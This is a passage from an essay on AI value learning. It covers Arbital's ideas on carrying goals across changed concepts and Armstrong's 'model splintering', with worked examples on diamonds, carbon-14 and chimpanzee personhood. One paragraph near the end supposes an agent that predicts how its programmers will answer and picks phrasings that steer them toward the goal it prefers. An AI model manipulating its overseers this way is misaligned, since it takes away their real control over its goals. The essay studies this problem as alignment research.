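The rule also assumes that we know what X consists of. If the old concept has split, we have to decide which Y inherits X's value. For the fire and the pepper, Arbital's default is that both inherit. For mass, that default would leave the agent in the laboratory with no way to weigh one successor against the other. A reader of Arbital's essay objects that heat as we feel it stays the same while physical theories change, so perhaps the feeling is basic and the moving particles are only a model of it. On this view the sensation inherits the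 value, and the rule does not exclude that choice.

Sometimes the old concept was a mistake. Suppose people had believed that warmth was good because of caloric, the supposed fluid. To preserve that belief, we would have to look for whatever in the new physics most resembles caloric, which Arbital suggests might be electricity. Arbital recommends going back to the feelings people had about warmth before they heard of caloric, and attaching those to the moving particles of the new physics. But Arbital does not claim to know how much to undo. It notes that belief in souls created equal by God helped bring about opposition to slavery, so anyone who discarded every moral view that grew out of a factual error might lose some of the best ones.

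Arbital also offers a test for a successful rescue, which is that the result should look like what you would have valued if you had grown up knowing the facts. This works for warmth, since children who learn early that heat is motion enjoy a fire as much as anyone. But the test cannot settle a case that depended on a decision. A child who grows up with IUPAC's definition will assume that carbon-14 is carbon. If Noddack's proposal had won, the same child would have learned about 260 elements and might find it just as obvious that carbon-12 and carbon-14 are different substances.

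Arbital's entry on ontology identification gives a reason to expect such cases, using the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. We used to apply "person" to whole human beings, and then we learned that minds have parts. Chimpanzees have some of these parts, including a smaller frontal cortex and some capacity for empathy and planning, but they lack language that can embed one phrase inside another. Even if we knew all the relevant facts about their brains, we would still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees, and any definition of "person" in terms of brain regions would settle that question. According to Arbital, a diamond agent that asks whether carbon-14 counts as carbon is in exactly the same position.

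The comparison between "carbon" and "person" goes too far in one respect. Chemists' purpose in naming elements makes it fairly clear whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. But we use "person" for many purposes, such as assigning blame, giving protection and choosing company, and a chimpanzee might count as a person for one of them and not for another. Arbital's more useful suggestion is that an agent could first work out how to carry its concept over to the central cases, such as carbon-12, and then identify the borderline cases and ask about them.

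### Treating the split as a warning

Armstrong starts from the borderline cases. He uses "model splintering" to mean that the concepts behind a goal break down in a new model, and he wants the agent to notice when this happens. In one of his examples, an AI learns from pictures in which smiling people have the word "happy" printed over them and unsmiling people have the word "sad". The reward could depend on either the faces or the words. When the AI discovers that it can change the words, it should generate both candidate rewards instead of printing "happy" on everything.

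Even simple pictures contain many candidate features. In another of Armstrong's tests, each image shows two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but a program could also rely on the left-hand curve of either zero, or on hundreds of other details. Armstrong found that more unlabeled images can narrow the choice. If the program sees many images with a zero above a one, it learns that the upper and lower digits can differ, while the two halves of a zero still appear together. Similarly, the diamond agent doesn't need to consider a distinction that never affects anything it encounters.

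Armstrong also proposes a measure of how much a split matters. Let *r* be a candidate for what the agent should maximise, let *f*(*r*) be a weight that is higher for simpler candidates and for those that fit the original examples better, and let *m*(*r*) be the most the agent could expect to achieve if *r* were its goal. The measure is

Σ *f*(*r*) · *m*(*r*) − *m*(Σ *f*(*r*) · *r*).

The first part of the measure is what the agent could achieve on average if it knew which candidate was right, and the second is what it can achieve by aiming at a weighted mixture of the candidates. Suppose the agent has time to make either ten carbon-14 diamonds or six ordinary ones. One candidate counts both kinds and the other counts only ordinary diamonds, and each has a weight of one half. If the agent knew which was right, it would make ten diamonds that count in the first case and six in the second, for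 an average of eight. If it doesn't know, its best plan is to make six ordinary diamonds, which count either way. The measure is 8 − 6 = 2, so the split matters. If the agent could make ten ordinary diamonds in the same time, the measure would be zero, and it could continue without settling which candidate is right.

When the measure is high, Armstrong wants the agent to be cautious or ask for guidance. A cautious agent would make the six ordinary diamonds. When no action is best on every candidate, the agent could give each candidate diminishing returns, so that it wouldn't completely sacrifice one for a small gain in another. Armstrong points out that few people could say how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but hardly anyone's answer would lead to a world without art or without people.

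Daniel Filan, who interviews Armstrong, objects that some candidate extensions leave no room for compromise. Suppose Filan wants a high bank balance. One extension of this wish is that he always wants it high, and another is that he wants it high until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and low after that. Once the blockchain reaches that length, whatever is good on one reading is bad on the other. Armstrong answers that an agent should ignore the second reading unless something in Filan's behaviour suggests it, just as scientists ignore "grue". This is sensible, but it means that an agent can be cautious only after something else has removed the contrived candidates. Armstrong accepts that splintering happens constantly and that the number of possible extensions keeps growing, so a warning that responded to all of them would never stop.

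Asking the programmers has limits too, even if the agent can still find them. Armstrong considers an agent that has become able to predict how people will answer each phrasing of a question, and so could choose its goal by picking the phrasing that leads to it. He suggests training the agent on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but he expects that a sufficiently capable agent would eventually be able to predict and steer the answers to those as well.

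The builders may also have no answer to give. If they never thought about isotopes, they would have to form a new intention about carbon-14, as LaPorte thinks the chemists did. That may be a good way to settle what the agent should do, since the goal is theirs. But Wilson's example of the islanders suggests that the builders' answer could depend on whether the agent first shows them the stone in a ring or in a battery.

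Another option is to avoid borderline cases. Armstrong remarks that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because there is a clear gap between humans and other animals, and that they would be much harder to apply if Neanderthals were still alive. One could respond to such cases by drawing the boundary generously, or by not creating them. The diamond agent can easily avoid creating them because it doesn't need to make diamonds from carbon-14. The agent that values mass can't avoid them, because the two quantities differ for everything that moves. Nor can we avoid the question of how to treat chimpanzees, since they already exist.
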